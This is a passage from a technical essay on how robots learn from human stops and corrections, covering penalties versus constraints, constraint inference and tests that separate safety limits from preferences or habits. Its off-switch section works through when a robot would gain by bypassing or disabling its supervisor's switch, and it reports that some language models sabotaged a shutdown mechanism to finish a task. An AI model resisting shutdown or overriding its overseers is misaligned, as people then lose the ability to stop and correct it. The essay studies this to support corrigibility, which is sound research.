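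Ramirez and colleagues, writing about deep learning in general rather than robots, object to using a fixed penalty for a non-negotiable requirement. They accept penalties for soft preferences, and for convex problems where the designer knows the right multiplier. A coefficient found for one task often fails on another because its effect depends on the scale of the other terms in the objective. Lowering the coefficient also relaxes the requirement, which can be mistaken for routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit from 1 fall to 2 is hard to miss.

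### Inferring limits from careful experts

Researchers have studied whether the distinction matters in practice more with demonstrations than with corrections. The goal is to infer an unknown constraint from the behavior of an expert who earns reward while respecting it. The usual approach nests three optimizations, which search for a cost function $c$, the multiplier $\lambda$ that enforces it, and the best policy given both.

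*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) shows that the search for $\lambda$ is often redundant, because the policy depends on $c$ and $\lambda$ only through their product. If the system can represent every positive multiple of its candidate cost functions, it can learn $\lambda c$ directly, and the problem becomes ordinary reward inference with a penalty term.

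The experiments tested this on five simulated bodies, including a walker, a swimmer and a pendulum, mostly with limits on horizontal position. With some changes to stabilize training, the simpler method earned more reward before its first violation than an established method with an explicit multiplier, and on most measures it violated the constraint less often. These results show that a penalty can describe a limit well enough in the environment where the system learned it. They don't prove that dropping the multiplier helps, because the two methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms and results varied widely between runs.

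*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a learned penalty stops working when the environment changes. One path earns 2 points but goes through an unsafe state, another earns 1 point and is safe, and the expert takes the safe one. A system that learns a penalty might subtract 1.5 points for entering the unsafe state, which lowers the unsafe path to 0.5. In the new environment, the unsafe path earns 2.5 points and the safe one 0.5. The unsafe path is now worth 1 point after the penalty, so the system takes it. A system that had learned that the state is forbidden would still avoid it.

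The same thing happened in four small grid worlds when random slips became twice as frequent and the reward for reaching the goal rose from 1 to 2, 7, 7 and 15, respectively. Rewards count for less the later they arrive, so a larger goal reward increases the gain from a shortcut through a forbidden square. The learned penalties led to unsafe policies, while the learned constraints brought violations down to zero and earned about as much reward as the expert.

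Constraints took longer to learn. Yue and colleagues' bound on the number of samples is larger for constraints by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ (100 when $\gamma = 0.9$), ignoring other constants. The extra samples are used to find actions that would have earned more reward than the expert's. In this framework, the constraint is the only possible reason for an expert to pass up such an action.

For the same reason, the guarantee covers only places where breaking the constraint would have been advantageous in both the old environment and the new one. Suppose the office building also has an unsafe balcony that nobody's route crosses. An expert's avoidance of the balcony is not evidence that it is unsafe, because the expert had no reason to go there. If a new collection point later makes the balcony a useful shortcut, the learned constraint may not include it. Stops have an advantage here, because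 a supervisor can stop a robot that wanders onto the balcony even when it gains nothing by going there.

A more serious qualification is that Yue and colleagues' guarantee assumes a hard constraint, with $\epsilon = 0$. If $\epsilon$ is above zero, a policy can visit any state as long as the total discounted cost stays within $\epsilon$, and a change in how the environment behaves can let it visit a dangerous state without exceeding that limit. The learned cost is still more robust than a penalty to changes in reward, but it no longer guarantees safety. Most workable limits allow some risk, so this weaker result usually applies.

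### What should carry over

Hugessen and colleagues nevertheless say that their method loses nothing in transfer, which seems to contradict Yue and colleagues' result. But the two methods transfer different things. Yue and colleagues add the old penalty, at its old size, to the new reward. Hugessen and colleagues propose keeping the learned function only as a description of what to avoid, imposing it as a constraint and finding a new multiplier. In the stairwell example, this means discarding the 4-point penalty but still counting passes along the edge, and requiring that count to be zero. On the urgent run, the multiplier then rises above 5 and the robot takes the corridor.

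So learning a penalty need not be a serious problem, provided that somebody knows it stands for a limit. The learned function doesn't contain that information, because a supervisor who merely dislikes seeing robots near the stairs could have produced the same function. Imposing it as a constraint would then make the robot refuse a shortcut that the supervisor would have allowed. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise accepts that a reward can penalize unsafe behaviour implicitly, but argues for modelling safety explicitly so that the learned reward is useful in new tasks.

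Treating the limit as a constraint doesn't solve every problem of transfer either. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that constraint inference generally recovers the set of states from which failure has become inevitable, rather than the failure itself, such as falling down the stairs. An expert who avoids the failure must also avoid those states, so the best policy is the same whether the system forbids the failure or the whole set, and safe demonstrations can't distinguish the two.

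The states from which failure is inevitable depend on the machine. In the earlier braking example, a robot moving at 2 m/s with brakes of 1 m/s² has to start braking 2 metres from the edge. If its owner copies the learned constraint to a heavier robot that brakes half as hard, that robot needs 4 metres to stop from the same speed. It could be 3 metres from the edge, satisfy the constraint and still be certain to fall. For a lighter robot, the copied constraint would be needlessly strict. The owner should instead copy the location of the edge, so that each robot can work out its own braking distance.

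### The off-switch game

In the cases so far, the supervisor could always stop the robot. But a robot that treats being stopped as evidence about value might also have a reason to prevent it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot would have such a reason.

In the game, a robot is considering an action that is worth $U$ to a person. The person knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The robot has three options:

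- It can act at once, bypassing the person, which yields $U$.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce its plan and wait, and the person then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

The robot wants whatever is best for the person. If the person always decides correctly, waiting yields $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is the difference between waiting and its next best option:

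$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that $U$ could be positive or negative. The robot gives up nothing to learn from the person's decision. The argument depends on the robot treating that decision as evidence, because a robot that regarded being switched off as a random failure, like a lightning strike, would have no such reason to leave the switch working.

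The stairwell numbers show how weak the incentive can be. On the urgent run, the shortcut is worth $U = 5 - p$, and the robot's estimate of $p$ is uniform between 2 and 6. $U$ is therefore uniform between −1 and 3. Acting at once is worth 1 point on average, and waiting is worth

$$\int_0^3 \frac{u}{4}\,du = 1.125.$$

The robot gains an eighth of a point from the supervisor's power to stop it. If it would lose more than that through the delay of waiting for approval, it does better not to wait. If it became sure that $p$ was between 3 and 5, it would have no incentive to wait, since $U$ could no longer be negative. It would then have nothing to learn from the supervisor, even though the supervisor would object as much as before.

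People also make mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to any distribution of beliefs and irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In its model, an irrational person always picks the worse option. If the robot at the stairwell thinks there is a probability $e$ that its supervisor is irrational in this sense, waiting is worth

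$$(1-e)(1.125) + e(-0.125) = 1.125 - 1.25\,e.$$

At $e = 0.1$ this equals 1, the value of acting immediately. So a robot that expects its supervisor to be wrong more than one time in ten will estimate that it does better by bypassing them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a milder kind of error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the incentive becomes

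$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi_H] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\dot\pi_H$ is how sharply the person's chance of approving rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the person's knowledge, and the second is what it would lose if they overruled it at random. As the robot becomes certain, $\sigma^2$ goes to zero and the gain disappears. When the robot is completely certain, waiting is optimal only if the person never errs.

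They don't always consider this a flaw. Their example is an automated car taking a toddler to preschool by itself, where giving the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible because only the car knows what it should do. But the robot at the stairwell may reach the same conclusion about its supervisor, because its model can't represent the supervisor's limit and the supervisor's stops therefore look like errors.

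### A stop as a binding instruction

The alternative is to treat a stop as an instruction that the robot obeys however valuable it estimates the action to be. With an ordinary utility function, a large enough gain can outweigh any finite loss. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) instead use a lexicographic utility function, which ranks outcomes first by whether the robot followed the shutdown instruction, and by how well it did the task only to break ties.

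After the supervisor presses stop at the stairwell, carrying on might score $(-1, 5)$ and halting $(0, 0)$. Halting ranks higher because its first entry is greater, and it would still rank higher if the 5 were 5,000. If the supervisor has told the robot to stay on, staying on has the greater first entry, so the robot gains nothing by shutting itself down.

The first entry must depend on the instruction because of an earlier impossibility result by Thornley, which Benavoli and colleagues re-prove in their own framework. A robot that prefers its button unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause the press. Any robot discriminating enough to be useful will often have one preference or the other. Benavoli and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a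 task.

A binding stop still doesn't teach the robot where the limit is, because it only governs what happens after the supervisor presses it. On the next urgent run, the robot could head for the stairwell again, ready to halt if told to, and cross the limit because the supervisor is away. To prevent this, a designer would have to put the limit itself into the first entry, along with the stop. But a dictionary ordering gives absolute priority to any difference in the first entry, however small. If the entry records the probability of a fall, a one-in-a-billion reduction outweighs every delivery, and the robot stays in its dock. The entry therefore has to record only whether the risk exceeds an allowed level.

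Defenders of the evidence reading can reply that the robot at the stairwell was overconfident. If it had considered penalties up to 100 points, its average estimate after the stops would have been 51, and it would have stayed in the corridor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend that designers represent uncertainty honestly, and Benavoli and colleagues agree that a robot needs to model its uncertainty if its supervisors are fallible. But with the same wide range, one stop from a supervisor who only mildly dislikes the shortcut would keep the robot away from it for almost any parcel. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, too, a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants defers more and achieves less.

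They also acknowledge that in their game, the off switch is the only source of information about what the person wants. If there were other sources, a robot might disable the switch, learn what the person wants from one of them, and then decide what to do. A binding stop prevents this, but it also makes the robot obey the toddler, so someone has to decide in advance who may press the button.

Benavoli and colleagues point out that people can't always rank their options, which is another problem for reading choices as evidence. Someone forced to choose between two things they find incomparable may choose differently on different days, and a system that assumes a complete ranking will treat this as irrational. A supervisor with a safety limit might well be unable to say how many points a pass along the stairwell is worth. If a designer insists on a number and gets 3 one week and 30 the next,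 the robot may treat the supervisor as unreliable and give less weight to their stops.

The robot can also use both readings, treating the press as binding when it happens and as evidence when it later updates its model. If the supervisor pressed the button by accident, obeying usually delays the robot by only a few seconds, and the robot can still discount the press when it learns. But if a machine can't halt immediately without danger, such as a humanoid in mid-stride, obeying means starting the safest available way to stop.

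## When preferences, habits and noise are misread

To avoid misreading limits as penalties, a designer could have the robot treat every stop as a safety limit. The robot would then never take the shortcut past the stairwell, however urgent the parcel. But if the supervisor's stop expressed only a preference worth 4 points, the supervisor would have allowed the shortcut on an urgent run, when it saves 5 points, and the robot would miss a net gain of 1 point.

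A robot that mistakes a preference for a limit is unlikely to learn otherwise from experience. It stays in the corridor, where nobody has a reason to intervene, so its log never includes an urgent run on which the supervisor would have let it pass. By contrast, a robot that puts too low a penalty on a real limit tries to cross it, and an attentive supervisor stops it again.

### Limits that nobody set

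One point per urgent run may seem a small loss for the sake of safety, but the losses grow when a robot collects such limits from several people. Suppose a delivery is worth 10 points and can go past the stairwell, down the long corridor or through the lobby. Three supervisors each dislike a different route, with penalties of 4, 3 and 2 points respectively. A robot that learns these preferences goes through the lobby and gains 8 points. A robot that learns them as limits has to stay inside all three permitted sets at once,

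$$S = S_1 \cap S_2 \cap S_3,$$

and no route does, even though each supervisor left two open.

Adding supervisors makes this more likely. If each of $n$ supervisors objects to any given route with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that none of $m$ routes remains is

$$\bigl(1-(1-q)^n\bigr)^m.$$

With three routes and $q = 0.2$, the chance that every route is ruled out is under 1% with one supervisor, 30% with five and 71% with ten. The risk is lower if supervisors tend to object to the same routes. Feldman and colleagues advise avoiding both regions when two labellers disagree, which rules out routes in the same way. This is good advice if both labellers have seen a real danger, and if all three routes are dangerous, the robot should stay in its dock.

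Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to separate limits that everybody shares from preferences that differ. They simulated 20 journeys across a small grid, half by an expert who liked walking on grass and half by one who liked rocks. Neither could enter water. The method received the journeys without labels, grouped them by inferred preference, and then looked for forbidden squares only among squares that no expert had visited. A square that one person avoids out of dislike therefore can't be classed as forbidden if somebody else walks on it. But the method would also miss a real limit if one careless demonstrator crossed it.

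The method correctly inferred that the water was forbidden, but it also forbade several harmless squares that neither expert had happened to visit. This happened because the model bases a journey's probability on how its reward compares with that of every other permitted journey. Forbidding an unused route therefore raises the likelihood of the routes that people did use.

Suppose there are four equally good routes, and three recorded trips all avoid the fourth. Forbidding that route raises the probability of each trip from 1/4 to 1/3, so the likelihood of the data rises by a factor of $(4/3)^3 \approx 2.4$. But someone choosing at random would avoid the fourth route on all three trips 42% of the time. Shah and colleagues' method guards against such weak evidence by adding a limit only if the likelihood rises by more than a threshold. The threshold helps less against habit, because if one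 person habitually avoids the fourth route on all of 20 trips, the factor is about 315.

Other methods get task goals and safety goals separately from the start. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes that constraint inference usually assumes a known task reward, and that a related approach for preference data needs separate labels for the two kinds of goal. A supervisor's stop provides neither the task reward nor such labels.

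A milder form of caution discourages the robot from entering unfamiliar states without forbidding them. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) does this by capping the estimated value of states unlike those in the demonstrations. In four simulated tasks, the method had lower safety-violation costs than methods that infer explicit constraints, but it gave up some reward in tasks with a lot of interaction. It can still be too cautious or not cautious enough where demonstrations are sparse.

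### Side effects of a push

In the earlier laptop example, the push also changed the weight on path length, about which the owner may have had no opinion. Bajcsy and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018), and Losey and colleagues later included it in their longer account. The robot assumes that each push is meant to change a single feature, and picks the one that changed most:

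$$i^* = \arg\max_i \bigl|F_i(\xi_H) - F_i(\xi_R)\bigr|.$$

It then updates only that feature's weight. In the laptop example, time above the laptop changed by 4 steps and path length by 1 unit, so the laptop weight becomes −0.4 and the length weight stays at −1. The choice of feature depends on the units. If the robot measured length in tenths of a unit, the change would be 10, and the rule would pick length. The method avoids this by scaling all features to the same sensitivity.

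A simulated person wanted the robot to carry a cup closer to the table but tended to pull it towards their own body as well. The person had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps on average when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one weight at a time. Some of the extra corrections undid what the robot had wrongly learned. The two rules performed identically when the simulated person made perfect corrections.

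Twelve people then tried both rules on a real robot arm carrying a cup. In one task, the arm's only error was holding the cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers showed participants the desired motion and told them which rule the robot was using.

| Measure at the end of the task | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and true weights | No significant difference | One at a time better |
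| Height of the cup | All at once better | One at a time better |
| Angle of the cup | One at a time better | One at a time better |

Updating one weight at a time also led to fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks, and participants felt less need to undo what the robot had learned. But they didn't push for significantly less time or with significantly less force. The worse result for height in the simpler task may come from pushes that were meant to lower the cup but tilted it more than they lowered it. The rule would then update the weight for angle and ignore height, which the person wanted to change.

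A push that repairs a side effect of an earlier one looks like a new preference when considered alone. This is one reason to interpret successive corrections together, as *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* does.

The robot may also lack a feature for whatever prompted the correction. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) argue in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this, because it only compares the available explanations without testing whether any of them is right. Their robot learns less from corrections that its known features explain badly. It therefore infers fewer false preferences, but it would also learn less from a stop prompted by a danger for which it has no feature.

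Sometimes no push on the robot's arm can isolate the reason for a correction. If a cup stands next to a laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) instead keep the robot's motion fixed and let the person move objects in a virtual version of the scene until the motion becomes acceptable. If moving only the laptop is enough, the cup was not the reason for the correction.

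They tested this on a case where only the laptop mattered. None of their models could learn that from corrections to the robot's motion, and all assigned high costs around both objects. When the training data showed the laptop being moved, one model learned a cost close to the true one. The others still failed or marked too large an area. The researchers generated all the corrections themselves, so the test shows that scene edits can provide the missing information, but it doesn't show that ordinary users would provide it.

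### What silence teaches

A correction that a supervisor fails to make can also mislead a learning system. Suppose a robot arm puts a blue shape into a red hole while its supervisor is looking away. The log shows a complete motion with no correction. If the system treats the lack of a correction as approval, it learns that blue shapes belong in red holes.

An unnecessary takeover usually does less damage than a missed correction. If the supervisor grabs an arm that was heading for the right hole and guides it there, the system still gets an example of success, though it may wrongly learn that the arm's original path was bad. After a missed correction, the only example is the failure. Much of the data also consists of steps without corrections. At ten recorded steps per second, an uncorrected ten-second failure adds 100 steps that the system treats as acceptable.

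The experiment by Wang and colleagues with competent and incompetent robots makes it possible to estimate how often silence misleads. With the incompetent robot, participants missed about five of the 48 planned failures and left nearly all of the 16 planned successes alone, so roughly five of the 21 uncorrected trials were failures. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
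|---|---|---|
| Share of corrected trials that needed no correction | 23% | 1% |
| Share of uncorrected trials that were planned failures | 1% | 26% |

Silence was reliable with the competent robot and corrections were reliable with the incompetent one. If the same pattern holds as a single robot improves, a learner should give less weight to silence early in training and less to corrections later, because fixed weights would be wrong at one of those stages.

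People are also silent just before they make a correction, and this silence is poor evidence of approval. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, assume that the robot's behaviour was losing value to the person during this time. In one version, each state leading up to the correction is worse than the previous one. In another, value rises to a peak and then drops, as when an arm starts well and then veers off.

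In a test of these ideas on 876 corrections by 120 people, comparisons between moments before the correction were good for predicting when people would step in, while comparing the corrected path with the robot's plan was better for inferring the person's goal. Using both kinds worked well for both purposes, including for people whose data the system had not seen in training. However, the method works backwards from a correction, so it can't recover a failure that nobody corrected.

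### Missed, false and late stops

A false correction can do more harm than a missed one. If the supervisor can only press stop, a false stop ends the attempt before it can succeed. Pronovost and colleagues explain why this matters for methods that penalize stops. If the supervisor misses a warranted stop with probability $p$, the average penalty shrinks from −1 to $-(1-p)$ but still has the right sign. But a false stop prevents the system from seeing what would have happened next.

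Their tests on the simulated lunar lander support this. RLIF learned only from the penalty, while RIFT also stayed close to a prior policy.

| Chance of missing a warranted stop, per step | RLIF landed successfully | RIFT landed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | 99% |
| 60% | 56% | 99% |
| 80% | 31% | 99% |
| 99% | 20% | 95% |

RLIF's figures are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. RIFT landed 61% of the time when 99% of episodes had false stops. It did far better than that even at the highest rate of missed stops.

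But the rate of false stops applies to a whole episode, while the rate of missed stops applies to each step. If the craft breaks the rule for 50 steps in a row, a supervisor who has a 99% chance of missing a warranted stop at each step still has a 40% chance of stopping the craft at some point. That supervisor is much better than one who misses 99% of failures altogether.

RIFT also worked when stops came late, even 64 steps late, because it could use its prior policy for much of the landing.

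The missed stops in these tests were random, so every kind of mistake still led to some stops. If a supervisor never notices one kind of failure, $p = 1$ for that failure, and its average penalty is zero no matter how many episodes the system records.

### Habits learned as goals

A supervisor's habits can also create goals that nobody has. Suppose a supervisor stops the robot on 95 of 100 runs at the stairwell corner, purely out of habit. If the system assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$, it estimates the value of stopping as

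$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.9 \text{ points}.$$

The true value is zero. The standard error of the estimate is about 0.46 points after 100 runs and about 0.05 after 10,000 runs at the same rate, so more data reduces the uncertainty around a wrong estimate.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found in simulations that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed reward inference far more than the differences between types of irrationality did. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and went to a nearby reward without noticing a better one further away. A system that assumed the person had seen both would infer that the nearby reward was nearly as good, or better. A system that accounted for the short horizon would avoid this mistake.

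A year later, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate the model of the person has to be. They first showed that, for any dataset from a task with continuous actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The construction changes the probabilities of exactly the actions in the dataset, so Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely in practice.

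Their second result puts a bound on the error. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward weights, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the person's actual policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where the right-hand side averages the mismatch between the two policies over the states the person visits. Halving the mismatch halves the bound on the squared error. Collecting more data from the same person doesn't lower the bound, because the mismatch stays the same.

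The bound requires both policies to be strongly log-concave in the reward weights, with $c > 0$ measuring how strongly. Roughly, once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Many biases satisfy this condition. In Hong and colleagues' simulations, the error stayed small when the mismatch was small, whether the demonstrator was short-sighted, misunderstood how the environment worked or was still learning the task.

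They also collected lunar lander demonstrations from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The unknown reward was the position of the landing pad, so a system that assumed skilled flying could infer the wrong position. The estimate improved as the researchers mixed more of the people's actual behaviour into the assumed model. This is encouraging, but a designer doesn't usually have the person's policy to mix in.

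The guarantee also excludes pure habits. If a supervisor stops the robot at a corner regardless of reward, the probability of a stop doesn't change with $\theta$. No positive $c$ then satisfies the condition, so the bound doesn't apply. Hong and colleagues' result is reassuring when people pursue their goals imperfectly, but not when their corrections have nothing to do with a goal.

*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) examines consistent errors that come from equipment rather than people's judgement. It considers competent operators whose controls, viewpoint or physical precision prevent them from showing the best behaviour. Goals inferred from their demonstrations reflect the same restrictions. For example, if an operator with a sluggish joystick swings wide at every corner, the robot may learn to value wide turns. The paper proposes letting the robot search for more efficient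 behaviour than the operator could demonstrate. But if the operator swung wide at a stairwell because of the drop, a robot that attributed the wide turn to the joystick would learn to cut that corner too.

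## How to tell a safety limit from other causes

Suppose the delivery robot has tried the shortcut past the open stairwell on 20 ordinary runs, and its supervisor has stopped it on 19 of them. The shortcut would save 2 points per run. A supervisor who enforces a safety limit but misses one attempt in twenty would produce this record. So would a supervisor who misses attempts at the same rate and whose dislike of robots near stairs outweighs the 2 points, or one who stops robots at that corner out of habit.

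Because the runs were all alike, they give only a stop rate of 95%, which each explanation can account for. A thousand more runs like these would measure the rate more precisely but wouldn't help distinguish between the explanations. Yue and colleagues face the same ambiguity in expert demonstrations. Several cost functions can explain the same behaviour, so they analyse the whole set that fits rather than choosing one. They also describe earlier research that narrowed down a reward by comparing experts who had the same goals in environments that responded differently to their actions. Distinguishing between explanations for corrections also requires changing the situation.

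### Changing one thing at a time

The table lists five changes and what each cause predicts. These predictions follow from the definitions of the causes, not from an experiment. They will be less distinct when a supervisor has mixed motives.

| Change | Safety limit | Preference | Habit | Rescue of a stuck robot | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the gain from crossing | Stops continue | Stops end once the gain is large enough | Stops continue | Help may come sooner | No change |
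| Put a rail at the stairwell | Stops end | Stops end only if the drop was the objection | Stops continue | No change | No change |
| Lengthen the stopping distance | Stops move away from the edge | Stops move only if the objection concerns danger | Stops stay at the usual spot | No change | No change |
| Change the supervisor | Stops continue, with a different margin | Stops vary with taste | Stops may disappear | Help continues | Rate varies with skill |
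| Repeat the situation | Stops on nearly every approach | Stops on a steady share of approaches | Stops on nearly every approach | Help only when the robot gets stuck | Occasional, scattered stops |

Adding the rail is a good test for habit. If the supervisor still stops the robot when it can no longer fall, the drop wasn't the reason, or isn't any more. But the rail may not distinguish a safety limit from a preference, because someone who mildly dislikes the risk of a fall would also stop intervening once the rail was in place.

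Lengthening the stopping distance has the same weakness, but it shows more about the limit if there is one. Suppose the robot carries a load that halves its braking, and the supervisor from the earlier example knows this. At 1 m/s they should now step in 2.3 metres from the edge instead of 1.3. The load changes the distance needed to stop but doesn't move the edge, so comparing the loaded and unloaded robots also helps to separate the edge from the states that lead inevitably over it. Qadri and colleagues found this separation impossible with one machine.

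Repetition mainly helps distinguish noise from other causes. Stopping at the same corner 19 times out of 20 is unlikely to be accidental, but either a safety limit or a habit could explain it.

### Changing the supervisor

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* turns a change of supervisor into a learning method. It assumes that each person $z$ scores behaviour by

$$r(s,a,z) = r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z) + r_{\text{share}}(s,a),$$

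where the shared part is $-K$ for an unsafe action and 0 otherwise. The personal parts may conflict. If a path has $L$ steps and the personal reward per step never exceeds $R$ in size, two paths can differ by at most $2LR$ in personal reward. Any penalty $K$ above that makes everybody rank every safe path above every unsafe one. With ten steps and personal rewards between −1 and 1, a penalty of more than 20 points is enough.

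Agreement among supervisors is weaker evidence of a safety limit than this suggests. Supervisors who trained together may share a habit, and everyone may dislike the same squeaky floor. The paper acknowledges that a score can be split into shared and personal parts in more than one way, and it assumes that the shared part is safety. A safety limit can also look like a personal quirk if only one supervisor knows the reason for it, such as that the robot's left brake sticks.

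Pooling everyone's judgements in a single reward model also means that the most active person can dominate it. With three routes to compare and unlimited data, a supervisor who contributes more than two thirds of the comparisons determines the whole ranking. In one test, a majority group contributed ten times as much data as the others. The learned reward still ranked safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but it overvalued whatever the majority liked.

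The paper's remedy is to learn a range of skills from the different users and train a second policy to choose among them for each new task. Every skill already respects what the users agree on, so combinations of skills should too. In simulation, this method greatly reduced safety costs and worked much better with unbalanced data than adding the learned reward to the task reward.

### Raising the stakes

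Raising the gain is the only one of the five changes that directly tests whether something can outweigh the supervisor's objection. Suppose a parcel makes the shortcut worth 7 points. The robot's software in the earlier example included no penalty above 6, so under its model, a supervisor with a preference would let the robot pass.

The following figures are illustrative. Before the run, the robot gives a limit and a preference a 50% chance each. Under a limit, the supervisor would stop the robot with a probability of 95%, which allows for lapses of attention. Under a preference the probability is 5%, which allows for slips. If the supervisor stops the robot,

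$$P(\text{limit} \mid \text{stop}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.05} = 0.95.$$

One stop when the stakes are high can distinguish a safety limit from other causes, which a thousand ordinary stops could not do. If the supervisor lets the robot pass instead, the probability of a safety limit falls to 5%.

But the calculation left out habit, which would also lead the supervisor to stop the robot 95% of the time. If the robot starts by giving limit, preference and habit a probability of one third each, then after the stop, limit and habit are at 49% each and preference is at 3%. Adding a rail can help the robot tell a limit from a habit. Suppose that with a rail in place, the supervisor would let the robot pass 95% of the time under a limit, 50% under a preference and 5% under a habit. If the supervisor does let it pass, the probability of a limit rises to 93%.

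The calculation also left out strong preferences. A supervisor whose objection is worth 20 points would stop the robot at 7 points just as reliably as one with a limit. If such strong preferences make up half of the probability assigned to preferences, the chance of a stop under a preference is 50%, not 5%, and a stop raises the probability of a limit from 50% to only 66%. Stopping a run worth 30 points would rule out a 20-point objection but not a 100-point one. A strong enough preference could explain a stop at any gain, so no finite series of stops can prove that a limit is absolute.

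The difference between a large penalty and an absolute limit matters less if the possible gains have a ceiling. If no delivery in the building can gain more than 30 points, the robot should behave the same way whether an objection is worth 100 points or is an absolute limit. The difference would matter again if the owner moved the robot to a hospital where some deliveries were worth 500 points.

The test is easy to spoil. The supervisor has to know that the parcel is urgent. The robot mustn't hurry because of it, or the danger will rise along with the gain. It also has to obey every stop during the test. A designer who doesn't want a real robot near a drop could use a simulation, though people may be more permissive when nothing can break.

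### Learning the limit apart from the reward

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) applies a version of the stake test to learning from demonstrations. Experts perform several tasks with different rewards while respecting the same constraint, which the learner must infer. The learner finds the best policy for each task under its current guess at the constraint. It then revises the guess to penalize whatever its own policies do and the experts don't, averaged over the tasks, and repeats. Places that experts avoid whatever the reward will stand out from those they avoid only when there is little to gain by going there.

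The paper gives conditions under which a constraint learned this way keeps the system safe on tasks it hasn't seen, but the analysis ignores errors from small samples. The method also requires the reward for each task as an input and assumes a shared constraint exists. If all the experts disliked the stairwell strongly enough, the method would learn their dislike as a constraint.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns from people's preferences and treats both the safety cost $c$ and the allowed total $d$ as unknown. The robot then has to satisfy

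$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) \le d$$

whatever its reward is. Doubling both $c$ and $d$ would permit exactly the same policies, so the aim is to find a constraint that works like the true one, not to recover its exact numbers. Keeping these quantities separate from the reward means that a more valuable parcel doesn't loosen the limit. However, the limit applies to an average. As Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, point out, a bound on expected cost doesn't guarantee that any individual run is safe.

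### Asking for the reason

A designer can also ask supervisors for their reason when they make the correction, as in the study of commuting drivers, which used voice notes. But a typical answer, such as "it was too close to the stairs", fits both a limit and a preference. Questions based on the table would be more useful. "Would you have let it through if the parcel had been urgent?" separates a limit from a weak preference, and "Would you have stopped it if there had been a rail?" separates a limit from a habit. The answers are still predictions, and people may predict their own behaviour badly.

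Frequent questions would also tire the supervisor. KnowNo, a method that Gao and colleagues review, limits them by asking only when the answer could change what the robot does. A language model scores several possible actions, and conformal prediction keeps enough of them to include the right one with a chosen probability. The robot acts if only one action remains and asks a person if several do. It could apply the same rule to the possible causes of a correction. After 19 ordinary stops, all three explanations would remain and the robot would ask. After a stop on a 7-point run, it would only need to ask about the rail.

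KnowNo's guarantee holds across new tasks like those used for calibration, not for each instruction. It also depends on the person answering correctly, and it doesn't cover whether the chosen action is physically safe.

Other systems use the robot's own records to explain failures. REFLECT, also in Gao and colleagues' survey, summarizes data from several sensors and has a language model explain what went wrong. AHA trains a vision-language model on simulated failures for the same purpose. Such a system could recognize that a trolley had blocked the delivery robot, which would make it more likely that the supervisor stepped in to rescue it. But these systems explain failures, and a supervisor who stops a robot before it fails may have been worried about something that never happened. The verbal annotations in *OopsieRecover* give a better indication of the supervisor's reason.

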